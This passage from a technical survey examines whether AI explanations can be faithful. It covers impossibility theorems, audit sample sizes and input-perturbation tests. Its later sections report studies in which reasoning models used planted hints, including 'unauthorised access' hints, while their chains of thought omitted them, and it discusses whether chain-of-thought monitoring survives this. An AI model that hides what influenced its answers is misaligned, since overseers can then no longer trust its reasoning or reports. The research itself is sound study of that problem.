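The theorem is about the largest error in a neighbourhood, which may be much larger than the average error. Suppose that 99% of inputs are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and the other 1% are spread evenly between 0.5 and 2. The tangent's largest error is still 2.25, but its average error is only about 0.011. Tests of self-explanations usually measure averages. For example, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes its measure as average-case and warns that it may not be enough where safety requires a worst-case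 guarantee.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines residual risk, an average-case counterpart of d, as the smallest average error that any admissible explanation can reach. Unlike d, it depends on how the inputs are distributed. When straight lines are used to explain x², the residual risk is 0.25 if the inputs are drawn evenly from 0 to 2, and 0.0025 if they are drawn evenly from 0.4 to 0.6.

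The theorem also places no limit on the size of Z₂, so it does not rule out faithful explanations in every small neighbourhood. For x², the tangent at any point is within 0.01 of the curve up to a distance of 0.1. A method that draws a new tangent for each input is therefore always accurate near that input. Han and colleagues write in their abstract that no method can perform optimally across all neighbourhoods, but their proof concerns a single explanation. The result does not apply to a method that fits a new explanation whenever the neighbourhood changes, and they conclude that the best explanation is the one fitted to the neighbourhood the user has specified.

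*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) tested linear explanations on four benchmarks and reports that both their measured accuracy and their theoretical guarantee improved as the neighbourhood shrank. At every neighbourhood width tested, LIME's error was about 1.2 to 1.6 times that of the two methods the paper introduces. Because the guarantee covers the worst case, it called for about 10^11 samples on one dataset, although about 1,000 were enough in practice.

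If a model's output jumps from 0 to 1 at an income of 25, any linear explanation will be wrong by at least 0.5 on one side of the jump, however small the neighbourhood. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) also shows that if the model could be any polynomial, a tangent, which gives its value and gradient at one input, puts no constraint on its decisions at any finite set of other inputs.

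The theorem also doesn't show that a different explanation would do better in Z₂. Suppose a lender can choose between only two explanations of its loan model, "it approves exactly the people with incomes of at least 40" and "it refuses everyone". The income rule is wrong only about people with a guarantor and an income of 25 to 39. "It refuses everyone" is wrong about those people and also about everyone with an income of 40 or more. The theorem applies to both explanations, since each is wrong somewhere, but "it refuses everyone" is not more faithful than the income rule in any neighbourhood.

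For yes/no decisions, the theorem has almost no content. If an error counts as 1 and a correct prediction as 0, then d is 0 when some explanation in G matches the model on every input, and 1 otherwise. When d is 1, the theorem implies only that an inexact explanation is wrong about at least one input, which is true by definition. In this case the theorem is a general version of the counterexamples that Jacovi and Goldberg considered unproductive.

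### When the ranking reverses

For someone choosing between explanations, it matters more that the better explanation in one neighbourhood may be the worse one in another. In the x² example, the tangent was better near 0.5, but the line 2x − 0.5 was better over the longer range. The same happens with yes/no decisions.

The loan model requires an income of at least 40, or at least 25 with a guarantor. Explanation B for our applicant's approval is "because the income is at least 25", which we read as a claim that the model approves everyone with such an income and no one else. B is wrong about everyone without a guarantor whose income is between 25 and 39. The table compares B with explanation A for whole-number incomes, with two applicants at each income, one with a guarantor and one without.

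| Incomes tested | Cases | Errors of A (guarantor) | Errors of B (income at least 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 to 34 | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| 16 to 44 | 58 | 14 | 15 |
| 15 to 45 | 62 | 16 | 15 |
| 20 to 60 | 82 | 26 | 15 |

Close to the applicant, A makes no errors and B is no more accurate than a coin toss. Across incomes from 20 to 60, B makes far fewer errors than A. Extending the range from 16–44 to 15–45 changes which explanation is more accurate, even though the applicant, the model and the explanations stay the same. If a tester includes only people with guarantors and incomes of 26 to 34, neither explanation makes any errors, so the tester cannot tell them apart.

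The ranking of two explanations can reverse whenever each is right about some input that the other gets wrong. A tester can then favour either one by drawing more of the inputs that only it gets right. If one explanation makes all of the other's errors, as with "it refuses everyone" and the income rule, no choice of neighbourhood will put it ahead. The condition for a reversal is easier to check than d, because two inputs are enough to show that a reversal is possible.

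### Model recovery

If the model itself belongs to G, then d is zero and the theorem no longer rules anything out. Han and colleagues use this case to check whether an explanation method can return the model itself, which they call model recovery. For example, a method that explains by weighted sums should be able to return a model that is a weighted sum, given a suitable amount of noise.

C-LIME, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients return the true weights, 2 and 5, for the model f = 2a + 5b at an input with a = 1 and b = 0.2. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by the value of its feature, which gives 2 and 1. Han and colleagues trace this to the loss in these five methods, which applies the surrogate to the perturbation instead of the perturbed input. A small change to the formula corrects this.

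However, the correction isn't always enough for methods that switch features on and off. For example, the model sin(πx) outputs 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0, so setting the feature from 1 to 0 doesn't reveal that the output rises to 1 in between.

Han and colleagues therefore recommend matching the method to the data. For continuous data, they recommend C-LIME, SmoothGrad, Vanilla Gradients or corrected versions of Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. For features that are either present or absent, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion. They find none of the eight methods suitable for features that can take several separate values. Text can fall into either of the last two groups. Deleting a word changes it from present to absent, but replacing "man" with "woman" is a choice among many possible words, so none of the eight methods is suitable.

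Passing this check is weak evidence of how well a method will perform on a language model, whose output is not a weighted sum of its input words. A method that fails the check isn't always wrong, because the scores 2 and 1 are correct as measures of how much each feature added to the output compared with a value of zero.

### The experiments

Han and colleagues tested their results on two tabular datasets. The first, from the World Health Organization (WHO), has 2,938 records on countries' health, economies and populations, with 20 features each. The models used these to predict life expectancy. The second, from the credit-scoring company FICO, has 9,871 applications, with 24 features each, for home equity lines of credit (HELOC), which are loans secured on a house. The models used these to predict whether the applicant had kept up payments without falling 90 days behind. For each dataset,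 the researchers trained one linear or logistic model and three small neural networks, then explained predictions for 100 randomly chosen test cases.

They first ran seven of the methods in two versions, one from a standard software library and one built from their own framework. The two versions of each method gave very similar explanations, which supports the claim that the methods are instances of local function approximation. A second experiment confirmed the theory of model recovery. When the model was linear, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients recovered its weights, and the other five methods recovered the weights multiplied by the input.

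The third experiment was meant to illustrate the no free lunch theorem. Each explanation ranked the features by importance, and the researchers then perturbed the features it ranked lowest. If the ranking is good, the prediction should barely change. They either set the features to zero (binary perturbation) or added random noise to them (continuous perturbation). LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best under binary perturbation, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best under continuous perturbation. The same pattern appeared in both datasets, and also when the researchers perturbed the highest-ranked features and looked for large changes in the prediction.

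This is good evidence that the choice of test can decide which method scores best. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because Han and colleagues report consistent results across their models, including linear regression, for which d is zero. A reversal can arise even in a linear model such as 2a + 5b. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, setting a to zero changes the output by 2, and setting b to zero changes it by 1. Adding 0.1 to a changes the output by 0.2, and adding 0.1 to b changes it by 0.5. Methods that return 2 and 1 will therefore score best when the test sets features to zero, and methods that return 2 and 5 will score best when it adds noise. At least part of the reversal in the experiment may come from the two groups of methods measuring different quantities, and not from the limits of simple explanations.

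### Applying the theorem to explanations in words

The theorem compares two functions, but an explanation such as "Because she has more experience" gives no output for a new pair of candidates until someone reads it and makes a prediction. To apply the theorem to self-explanations, we therefore need a reader R, either a person or a program, that takes an explanation s and an input x and returns a prediction R(s, x). Each explanation s then corresponds to a function g(x) = R(s, x), and G is the set of functions that the reader can produce from the permitted explanations.

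Researchers already use arrangements like this. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". A few lines of code could turn this explanation into a prediction for every possible prompt. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) uses a language model as the reader and calls the resulting set of functions the "explanation-induced class". Li's explanations, however, describe patterns in data, not a language model's decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compares a self-explanation to a LIME surrogate and uses other language models to make the predictions.

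The reader has to stay fixed, because otherwise anyone could defend a bad explanation by reinterpreting it. For example, after "because there is a guarantor" failed as a general rule, they could take it to be about only this applicant. Readers also differ in how much they learn from the same text. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked judge models to predict another model's answer to a new question, given the original question and that model's answer and explanation. Chains of thought from Llama-3-8B raised the accuracy of GPT-5 mini by 24.0 percentage points and that of DeepSeek-R1 by 17.9 points. The value of d for a language model therefore depends on the reader as well as on the model and the permitted explanations.

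A low d is informative only if the reader could not have made the same predictions without the explanation. If the reader is an exact copy of the model being explained, it can ignore the explanation and answer the new question itself. For a model without randomness, every prediction would be correct and d would be zero, even if the explanation were blank.

The explanation's length must also be limited. If the number of possible inputs is finite, a long enough text can list the model's decision on every one, and a reader who looks up the input will never be wrong. Even a short text may fully describe a simple model. The full rule for the loan model, "income of at least 40, or at least 25 with a guarantor", takes 12 words, so d is 0 under a 12-word limit and 1 under a limit that allows only one condition. Nobody knows of a comparably short rule for a large language model.

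Language models often give different answers on different runs, so it makes sense to let f(x) be the probability of an answer. This also makes d more informative than it is for yes/no decisions. In the nurse example, GPT-3.5 chose Candidate A at most 26% of the time when the candidate was a man and 70% of the time when the researchers changed the candidate to a woman. A reader who relies on an explanation that mentions only age, skills and traits, which were the same in both versions, must predict the same probability for both. At least one prediction will then be wrong by 22 percentage points or more. So if G contains only explanations that lead the reader to ignore gender, d is at least 0.22. Finding the exact value would require searching every possible prompt, but one pair of prompts is enough to set a minimum.

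An explanation can avoid the theorem by stating which inputs it covers. "For incomes from 26 to 34, the model approves exactly the applicants who have a guarantor" is short and true without exception. The theorem does not contradict it, because the proof requires a g that gives an output for every input, and this explanation gives none for an income of 45. A reader who declines to predict outside the stated range will make no errors, but will learn nothing about applicants outside it. The theorem applies again once the reader assumes that the same rule holds at 45.

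## Proofs about explanation length, shifted inputs and auditing

The no free lunch theorem depends on the choice of explanation class, so allowing richer explanations can always lower its bound. Two later proofs restrict only the length of explanations and allow any form. Other results concern how an explanation's accuracy changes with the mix of inputs, and how much readers and auditors can learn from explanations without examining the model.

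### Explanations simpler than the model

The length of a description depends partly on the language. To limit this dependence, Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a long record of coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. The choice of programming language makes only a limited difference, because a fixed-length translator can run programs from one language in another.

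Let K(f) be the complexity of the model f, meaning the length of the shortest program that computes it, and let K(g) be the complexity of an explanation g that gives a prediction for every input. Rao proves that if g is sufficiently simpler than f, their predictions differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

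Rao's theorem improves on the pigeonhole argument, which showed only that some models must get an inaccurate explanation, because it applies to any model that is more complex than its explanation. But it doesn't show where the error is, and it shows little about its size. Rao's bound on the worst error is the smallest possible distance between one of the model's outputs and a different output. For yes/no decisions, this means only that the explanation is wrong about at least one input. If the output is a probability rounded to whole percentage points, the bound is 0.01, and without rounding it is zero.

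The error can be tiny even when the difference in complexity is large. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) starts with a simple probability distribution over possible outputs and moves a very small amount of probability between two outputs, one of which only a very long program can specify. Any program for the new distribution must also be long, because comparing the two distributions reveals that output. The simple distribution still matches the new one almost perfectly.

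The average error can be zero, although Rao states that it must be above zero. Suppose a lender's model follows complicated rules for incomes above 10 million, and nobody with such an income applies. A short explanation that leaves out those rules is wrong about some possible inputs, but its average error over actual applicants is zero. Rao also proves that, for a given limit on complexity, the best explanation of a small region is at least as accurate there as the best explanation of the whole input space is overall.

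The theorem is hard to apply to a real language model because no general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. The size of the model's file gives only an upper limit on its complexity. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a model with 7 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits, and that a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. Reading the weights would therefore take about 14 years, but nobody knows whether a much shorter program could compute the same function.

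When an explanation is in words, the reader's complexity also counts, because the function that makes the predictions can be as complex as the explanation and the reader combined. If the reader is a large language model, even a one-line explanation may correspond to a very complex function. Rao's theorem guarantees an error only if the explanation and the reader together are simpler than the model being explained.

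### Length, performance and complete faithfulness

Suzuki and Wang prove that an AI system cannot combine a complex environment, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness. They call this a quadrilemma. They use shortness as a stand-in for interpretability, on the grounds that nobody can take in an extremely long explanation. Their result also covers long explanations that might be easy to follow because they are repetitive, since these have short equivalents.

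For an input x and an output y, they prove that

−log Q(y | x) + L·|e| + 2 log(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

With logarithms to base 2, each term is a number of bits:

- Q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y, and −log Q(y | x) measures how much y would surprise it. The surprise is 0 if the model is certain of y, and rises by 1 each time the probability halves. A model performs well if the correct outputs cause little surprise.
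- |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the largest number of bits needed for a character (7 for basic English text). L·|e| is therefore the explanation's length in bits.
- 2 log(L·|e| + 1) is a small extra cost for marking where the explanation ends. For an explanation of 8,000 bits, it is about 26 bits.
- C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. This is how the inequality measures the complexity of the environment.
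- c is a constant that depends on the program that interprets explanations, but not on the model, the input or the output. It is negative, so it weakens the bound.

If the correct outputs are complex, either the model's surprisal or the length of its explanations must be large on average, taken over the inputs that arise and their correct outputs.

The definition of complete faithfulness is very demanding. A fixed program must be able to use the explanation to calculate the model's probability for every possible output, to any desired precision, even if the explanation covers only a single input. An explanation that names the two main reasons for a decision isn't meant to provide that much information.

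The proof treats the explanation as part of a compressed message. Suppose we want to send y to someone who already has x. We first send the explanation, from which the recipient can calculate the model's probabilities. We then send a code for y, using a standard method that gives likelier outputs shorter codes, which takes about −log Q(y | x) bits. A program can produce y from x using the explanation and the code, so their combined length cannot be much less than C(y | x).

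A complex output can have a short explanation. Suppose the task is to produce 1,000 random coin flips, and the model gives every sequence the same probability. A typical sequence has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but its surprise under the model is also 1,000 bits. The inequality therefore allows a short explanation, and "every sequence is equally likely" is completely faithful. Now suppose the correct output is one particular random sequence of 1,000 bits, which the model has memorised and produces with near certainty. The surprise is close to zero, so if we ignore c, the explanation needs about 1,000 bits, or 140 characters, and in effect has to contain the sequence.

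The inequality therefore matters when the model can predict the right output but no short program can produce it from the input. Suzuki and Wang prove that such cases exist, but not that ordinary language tasks are among them. They argue that these tasks are included because programs generated text poorly until language models became very large. This argument is plausible, but nobody can check its conclusion directly because the complexity is not computable.

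The inequality sets no useful limit on explanations of a single binary decision, such as a loan decision or a choice between two nursing candidates. However difficult the question, one of two short programs, "print yes" or "print no", gives the right output. C(y | x) is therefore at most a small constant, and even a blank explanation can satisfy the inequality. The limit can be more useful for 1,000 decisions taken together, because the list of answers may have a complexity of up to about 1,000 bits.

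It can also cover more of the model's internal steps. Suzuki and Wang point out that we can treat the network's internal values as part of its output, which makes even a yes/no decision a long output. If the computation is deterministic, an explanation that determines all these values must be about as long as the shortest program that produces them from the input, apart from c and the small logarithmic term.

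The constant c makes the result very hard to apply to self-explanations. In the proof, c lowers the bound by at least three times the length of the interpreting program. This reduction is small if explanations are formal rules that a short program can read. But if interpreting them takes a language model of 56 billion bits, the reduction is at least 168 billion bits, far more than the complexity of any ordinary answer. A tighter proof might remove the factor of three, but the remaining 56 billion bits would still make the bound useless for a single answer.

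Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations are never completely faithful. That is reasonable for complete descriptions of complex behaviour. But they leave partly faithful explanations to future work, so their result doesn't show how accurate a short explanation can be. It also doesn't show that lenders cannot meet the American duty to give accurate principal reasons for refusing credit, which requires much less than a complete description.

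### When the mix of inputs changes

An explanation's errors do little harm while they fall on rare inputs, but those inputs may become more common. Li calculates the effect. The theorem compares a "ground-truth model", which captures the real relationship between features and outcomes, with a model built from an explanation. It makes two main assumptions:

- On the original distribution of inputs, the average losses of the two models differ by at most ε₀.
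- In some region A, the explanation-based model's average loss is higher by at least δ.

Suppose a share λ of the inputs comes from region A and the rest from the original distribution. Li proves that the explanation-based model's average loss then exceeds the ground-truth model's by at least λδ − ε₀. If λ is 0.1, δ is 0.5 and ε₀ is 0.01, the excess is at least 0.04.

The proof uses a weighted average. On the share of inputs from the original distribution, the explanation-based model can be better by at most ε₀. On the share λ from region A, it is worse by at least δ. Li also shows that the shift changes the probability of any event by at most λ. Unlike the no free lunch theorem, this result concerns average error and accounts for how far the inputs have to shift.

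However, Li assumes that region A exists and doesn't derive it. The paper motivates the assumption with the principle that an explanation simpler than a model must differ from it somewhere. This principle is not quite enough to show that A exists, because the difference might fall only on inputs that never occur, or the explanation might be closer to the real outcome than the model is where the two differ.

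Li also uses "faithful" to mean true to relationships in the data. In one example, Li generated artificial credit scores from a formula in which credit utilisation had slightly more influence than delinquencies (25 against 24). For one neural network trained on these scores, SHAP gave utilisation 22.6 and delinquencies 25.4. If the network relied more on delinquencies, that ranking would be faithful to the network but not to the data.

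The same calculation works for faithfulness to a model if we replace the real outcome with the model's own decision. Let ε be the explanation's original error rate and δ its error rate in region A. After the shift, its error rate is

(1 − λ)·ε + λ·δ

The nursing explanation that mentioned only age and skills had an error rate of 1% when the genders were swapped in 1% of questions. If a tenth of the questions come from the swapped group, where the explanation is always wrong, and the rest come from the old mix, its error rate rises to 10.9%.

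This version applies to explanations in words as long as the reader stays the same, although Li's paper covers only tabular data. In either version, a tester has to find the region where the explanation fails before calculating how much a shift would matter.

### What readers can infer from feature scores

People often use feature attributions to work out what would happen if an input changed. A loan applicant might take a positive score for income to mean that a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that this inference can be no better than a guess, even for small changes to the input being explained.

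Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for an input and its average output on a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score that its own effect would get alone.

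The theorem also assumes the features are continuous, although Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values. Some of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes that interests the reader. The possible models must include functions made of joined straight lines, which neural networks can represent.

Suppose the reader wants to know which of two ways a model behaves near the input, such as whether its output rises or falls with income. One accuracy rate, the specificity, is the chance of a correct answer when the output rises. The other, the sensitivity, is the chance of a correct answer when it falls. Both are worst cases over all the models that behave in that way. The theorem states that

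specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so the two rates add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin achieves the same total, with 0.5 for each.

A model with one feature shows how the proof works. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. The table gives the outputs of two piecewise-linear models.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score |
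|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near the input | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Falling near the input | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The models have the same score, so the score cannot distinguish them, even though a slight increase in the feature raises one model's output and lowers the other's. The general proof constructs such a pair for any two kinds of local behaviour by adjusting the models far from the input until their scores match. A score of zero is equally ambiguous, because a model can have the same output at the input and the baseline while changing steeply near the input.

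This failure is stronger than the one in the no free lunch theorem, which guarantees an error only in some neighbourhood. Here the reader may be wrong about the neighbourhood they asked about, because the score correctly measures the difference from the baseline but the reader wanted to know about a small change.

The theorem shows that, without knowing more about the model, nobody can guarantee that SHAP and Integrated Gradients will do better than guessing. This doesn't mean the methods always mislead, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn at random, they proved that under certain conditions on the input and baseline, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction for 25% to 50% of models.

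They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They asked whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. To find the right answers, they ran the networks on slightly changed copies of each input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. These results suggest that the problem extends beyond specially constructed models.

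Plain gradients, where they exist, are guaranteed to show whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs. In one of their examples, a tester checks whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms. In the worst case, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

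The theorem doesn't directly cover self-explanations, since they don't usually contain scores that add up to a total. It does cover sentences that only restate SHAP scores, such as "your income increased your chance of approval by 12 points", because rewording a score adds no information about what a higher income would do.

The central step of the proof also applies to explanations in general. If two models can give the same explanation but differ in the behaviour the reader cares about, the reader cannot tell from the explanation alone which model produced it. "Because there is a guarantor" could come from a model that would have refused the applicant without one, or from a model that ignores guarantors and invents its reasons. To tell them apart, the reader needs either another decision or some evidence of how the explanations were produced.

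### How many cases an auditor needs

People affected by a model's decisions usually cannot run the model on inputs of their choice, but they could pool the decisions and explanations they have received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask how many such cases an auditor would need in order to check the explanations.

In their framework, each explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple rule for predicting the model's decisions there. Its local loss is the share of inputs in the region for which the rule gives the wrong decision. The auditor chooses a threshold γ and tries to estimate the proportion of explanations whose local loss is at least γ. The auditor sees only a random sample of inputs, with the decision and explanation for each.

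To check one explanation, the auditor needs other cases from the same region. The number of cases needed therefore depends mainly on the locality, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define as the smallest share of all inputs that any explanation's region contains. The table shows how many cases to expect in each region if the auditor has 10,000 cases and all regions are the same size.

| Share of all inputs in a region | Expected other cases in the region |
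|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 |

With regions of one in a million, only about 100 of the 10,000 explanations would have even one other case to check against.

Pooling these few checks may not help. Suppose one lender's explanations are each wrong about 10% of the people in their region. At another lender, half of the explanations are each wrong about 20% of people and the other half are always right. If γ is 15%, none of the first lender's explanations are unacceptable, but half of the second lender's are. An auditor who sees one other person per region will still find errors in about 10% of checks at both lenders. To tell the lenders apart, the auditor needs to see at least two other people from the same region. With two, the explanation is wrong about both people in 1% of regions at the first lender and 2% at the second.

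Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's lower bound extends this idea. They construct models that an auditor cannot distinguish without many cases from the same region, and the number required grows as the auditor demands more precision. Let p be the locality and ε the larger of two permitted margins of error, one for the threshold and one for the estimated proportion. For any auditing method, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time, unless the number of cases exceeds

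c₀ / (ε · p^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are fixed positive numbers. When ε is small, the requirement grows almost in proportion to 1/p. The proof assumes that ε is below 1/48, γ is below 1/3 and p is very small compared with the margins of error. It also requires at least one feature that varies continuously.

They also give an auditing method that always works with enough cases. It splits the sample in two and uses the second half to check the explanations in the first. The number of cases it needs also grows in proportion to 1/p, so the size of the regions largely determines whether an audit is feasible.

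The region an explanation covers can become extremely small when inputs have many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the inputs lie on three nested spheres. The model gives one answer on the inner and outer spheres and the opposite answer on the middle one. An explanation that uses a flat boundary near a point on the outer sphere either is wrong about at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all inputs, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit is about one input in 1.2 billion.

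Making explanations accurate therefore conflicts with making them easy to check. A simple rule that fits is easier to find for a smaller region, but the auditor then has fewer cases to check it against. In the extreme, an explanation that covers only its own input is always correct but reveals nothing beyond the decision. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out that even a successful audit is not enough to establish trust, because a rule can match the decisions and still mislead people in other ways.

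They conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations of this kind for complex models with many features. That conclusion depends on the regions being small. In tables with few features, an explanation may cover thousands of people, as one of the Anchors rules for the census data did, and users' pooled records could then be enough to audit it.

The framework doesn't fit self-explanations neatly because they rarely state the region of inputs they cover, and it excludes SHAP for the same reason. The lower bound also doesn't strictly apply to text-only inputs, since words don't vary continuously. Comparable cases are still scarce, though, because two people seldom send a language model nearly identical prompts. How easily an explanation can be tested also depends on its wording. A few records may be enough to disprove "The model approves everyone with a guarantor", because it covers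 many applicants, but "The model approved you because of your particular circumstances" may leave no other applicants to check it against.

An auditor who can submit new inputs doesn't have to wait for similar cases to turn up. If the region is defined clearly enough to generate random inputs from it, 1,000 of them are enough to estimate the explanation's error rate there to within about 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region is.

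## Experiments that change the input and check what the explanation admits

An auditor who can submit new inputs can also discover what an explanation omits. Many experiments on self-explanations and chains of thought look for omissions this way, including the one that swapped the genders in the nursing question.

### The common design

A tester asks a model for a decision and an explanation, changes one thing in the input, and asks again. If the decision changes, the tester checks whether the explanation names the thing that changed. There are four possible results.

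| | Explanation names the factor | Explanation omits the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changes | No sign of a fault | May be incomplete |
| Decision stays the same | May be unsound | No sign of a fault |

Most studies look only at cases where the decision changes, so they detect incomplete explanations but not unsound ones. Unsoundness is harder to establish by changing one factor at a time. For example, the loan model approves an applicant who has a guarantor and an income of 45. It would still approve them without the guarantor, or with the guarantor and an income of 30. Neither change affects the decision, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither factor matters.

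A language model's decisions also vary from run to run, so a tester needs many runs, or a baseline that shows how often the model gives the new answer to the unchanged input.

Three early studies differ mainly in what they changed, and so in the neighbourhood they sampled. Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased the prompts by adding a suggested answer to a question or preceding it with worked examples whose answer was always "A", according to *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023). A chain of thought failed the test if the cue changed the model's answer and the reasoning did not mention the cue. The neighbourhood was each question with and without the cue.

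In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained a helper model to insert words that would change the decision. In the worst combination of model and dataset, for 46.38% of inputs the helper found an insertion that changed the decision but that the explanation didn't mention. Counting randomly chosen insertions as well raised the highest total to 59.04%. The helper searched for failures in a neighbourhood of inputs with a few added words, so the percentages measure how often a search succeeds, not how many ordinary explanations are unfaithful.

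Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked a model which words it needed to classify a text, replaced those words with a "REDACTED" marker, and asked for the classification again in a new conversation. If the model could still classify the text, the words were not necessary. This tested each explanation on only one changed input, which was determined by the explanation itself. The results varied with the model, the task and the form of explanation. For Llama 2 70B, lists of important words passed the test on only two of the four datasets.

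### Hints about the answer

In April 2025, Anthropic published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which applied the design of Turpin and colleagues to models that write a long chain of thought before answering. The neighbourhood was a set of multiple-choice questions, each with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated one of the options. Others were more suspicious, such as a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, along with the answer.

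When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access message, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

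Anthropic also trained a version of Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its chain of thought would also disclose more. The mention rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

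These percentages depend partly on who decides what counts as a mention. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, cites the 39% figure for R1 as an example of a number that looks like an objective property of the model but is not. Researchers usually use another language model to detect mentions, which can be unreliable. In Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the judge model agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. Agreement can be high despite such poor detection when most chains of thought contain no mention.

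The kind of hint also matters. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that an earlier comparison, which found reasoning models much more faithful than ordinary ones, used only hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with people.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their neighbourhood was a set of difficult science questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. For each model, they used 60 questions that it could usually answer correctly without a hint. A simple hint stated the wrong answer in data surrounding the question. A complex hint gave a rule, and the model had to calculate which answer it favoured.

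All eleven models followed simple hints more often than they chose the same wrong answers without a hint. Dhoot and colleagues measured unfaithfulness as the rate at which a model followed a hint without mentioning it, minus the rate at which it chose the same answer without a hint. For simple hints, this difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but almost always acknowledged doing so.

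One explanation is that a model cannot do a long calculation in a single pass through its network, so it has to write the steps down, where a reader can see them. Dhoot and colleagues note that their experiment can't rule out another explanation, that models are less inclined to follow a hint once they have to reason about it explicitly. Necessity also can't fully explain the result, because some models usually showed their working even for certain complex hints they could work out without writing anything. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that this is a habit from training, and warn that further training could remove it.

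How often a model followed hints did not predict how often its explanations omitted them. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but ranked in the middle for omissions. GPT-5.5 omitted them most often but was only moderately likely to follow them. The two rates also moved in opposite directions between two consecutive training stages of OLMo 3, a model whose intermediate versions are public. After the first of these stages, it followed hints more than at any other point, and its explanations usually mentioned them. After the second, it followed hints less often, but its explanations were more likely to present the hinted answer as the model's own conclusion.

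### Factors already in the question

Planted hints test whether a model discloses an influence the researchers chose. Matton and colleagues instead tested concepts already in the question, such as age, gender or a patient's symptoms. A second language model listed these concepts and wrote new versions of the question, each with one concept swapped or removed. These versions formed the question's neighbourhood.

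They measured a concept's effect by how far the change moved the probabilities of the answers. If P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and P′(y) is its probability after the change, the effect is

Σ P′(y) · log( P′(y) / P(y) )

averaged over the changed versions. The sum runs over the possible answers, and the effect is zero if no probability moves. In the nursing question, where swapping the genders raised Candidate A's share from 26% to 70%, the effect is 0.70 · log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 · log(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42 with natural logarithms.

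The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite them. It is 1 if the two match perfectly and negative if the explanations tend to cite the concepts with the smallest effects. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with the measurements, while the rich man double-checked the oven. The model had to say who was "generally incompetent" and could answer "undetermined".

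| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
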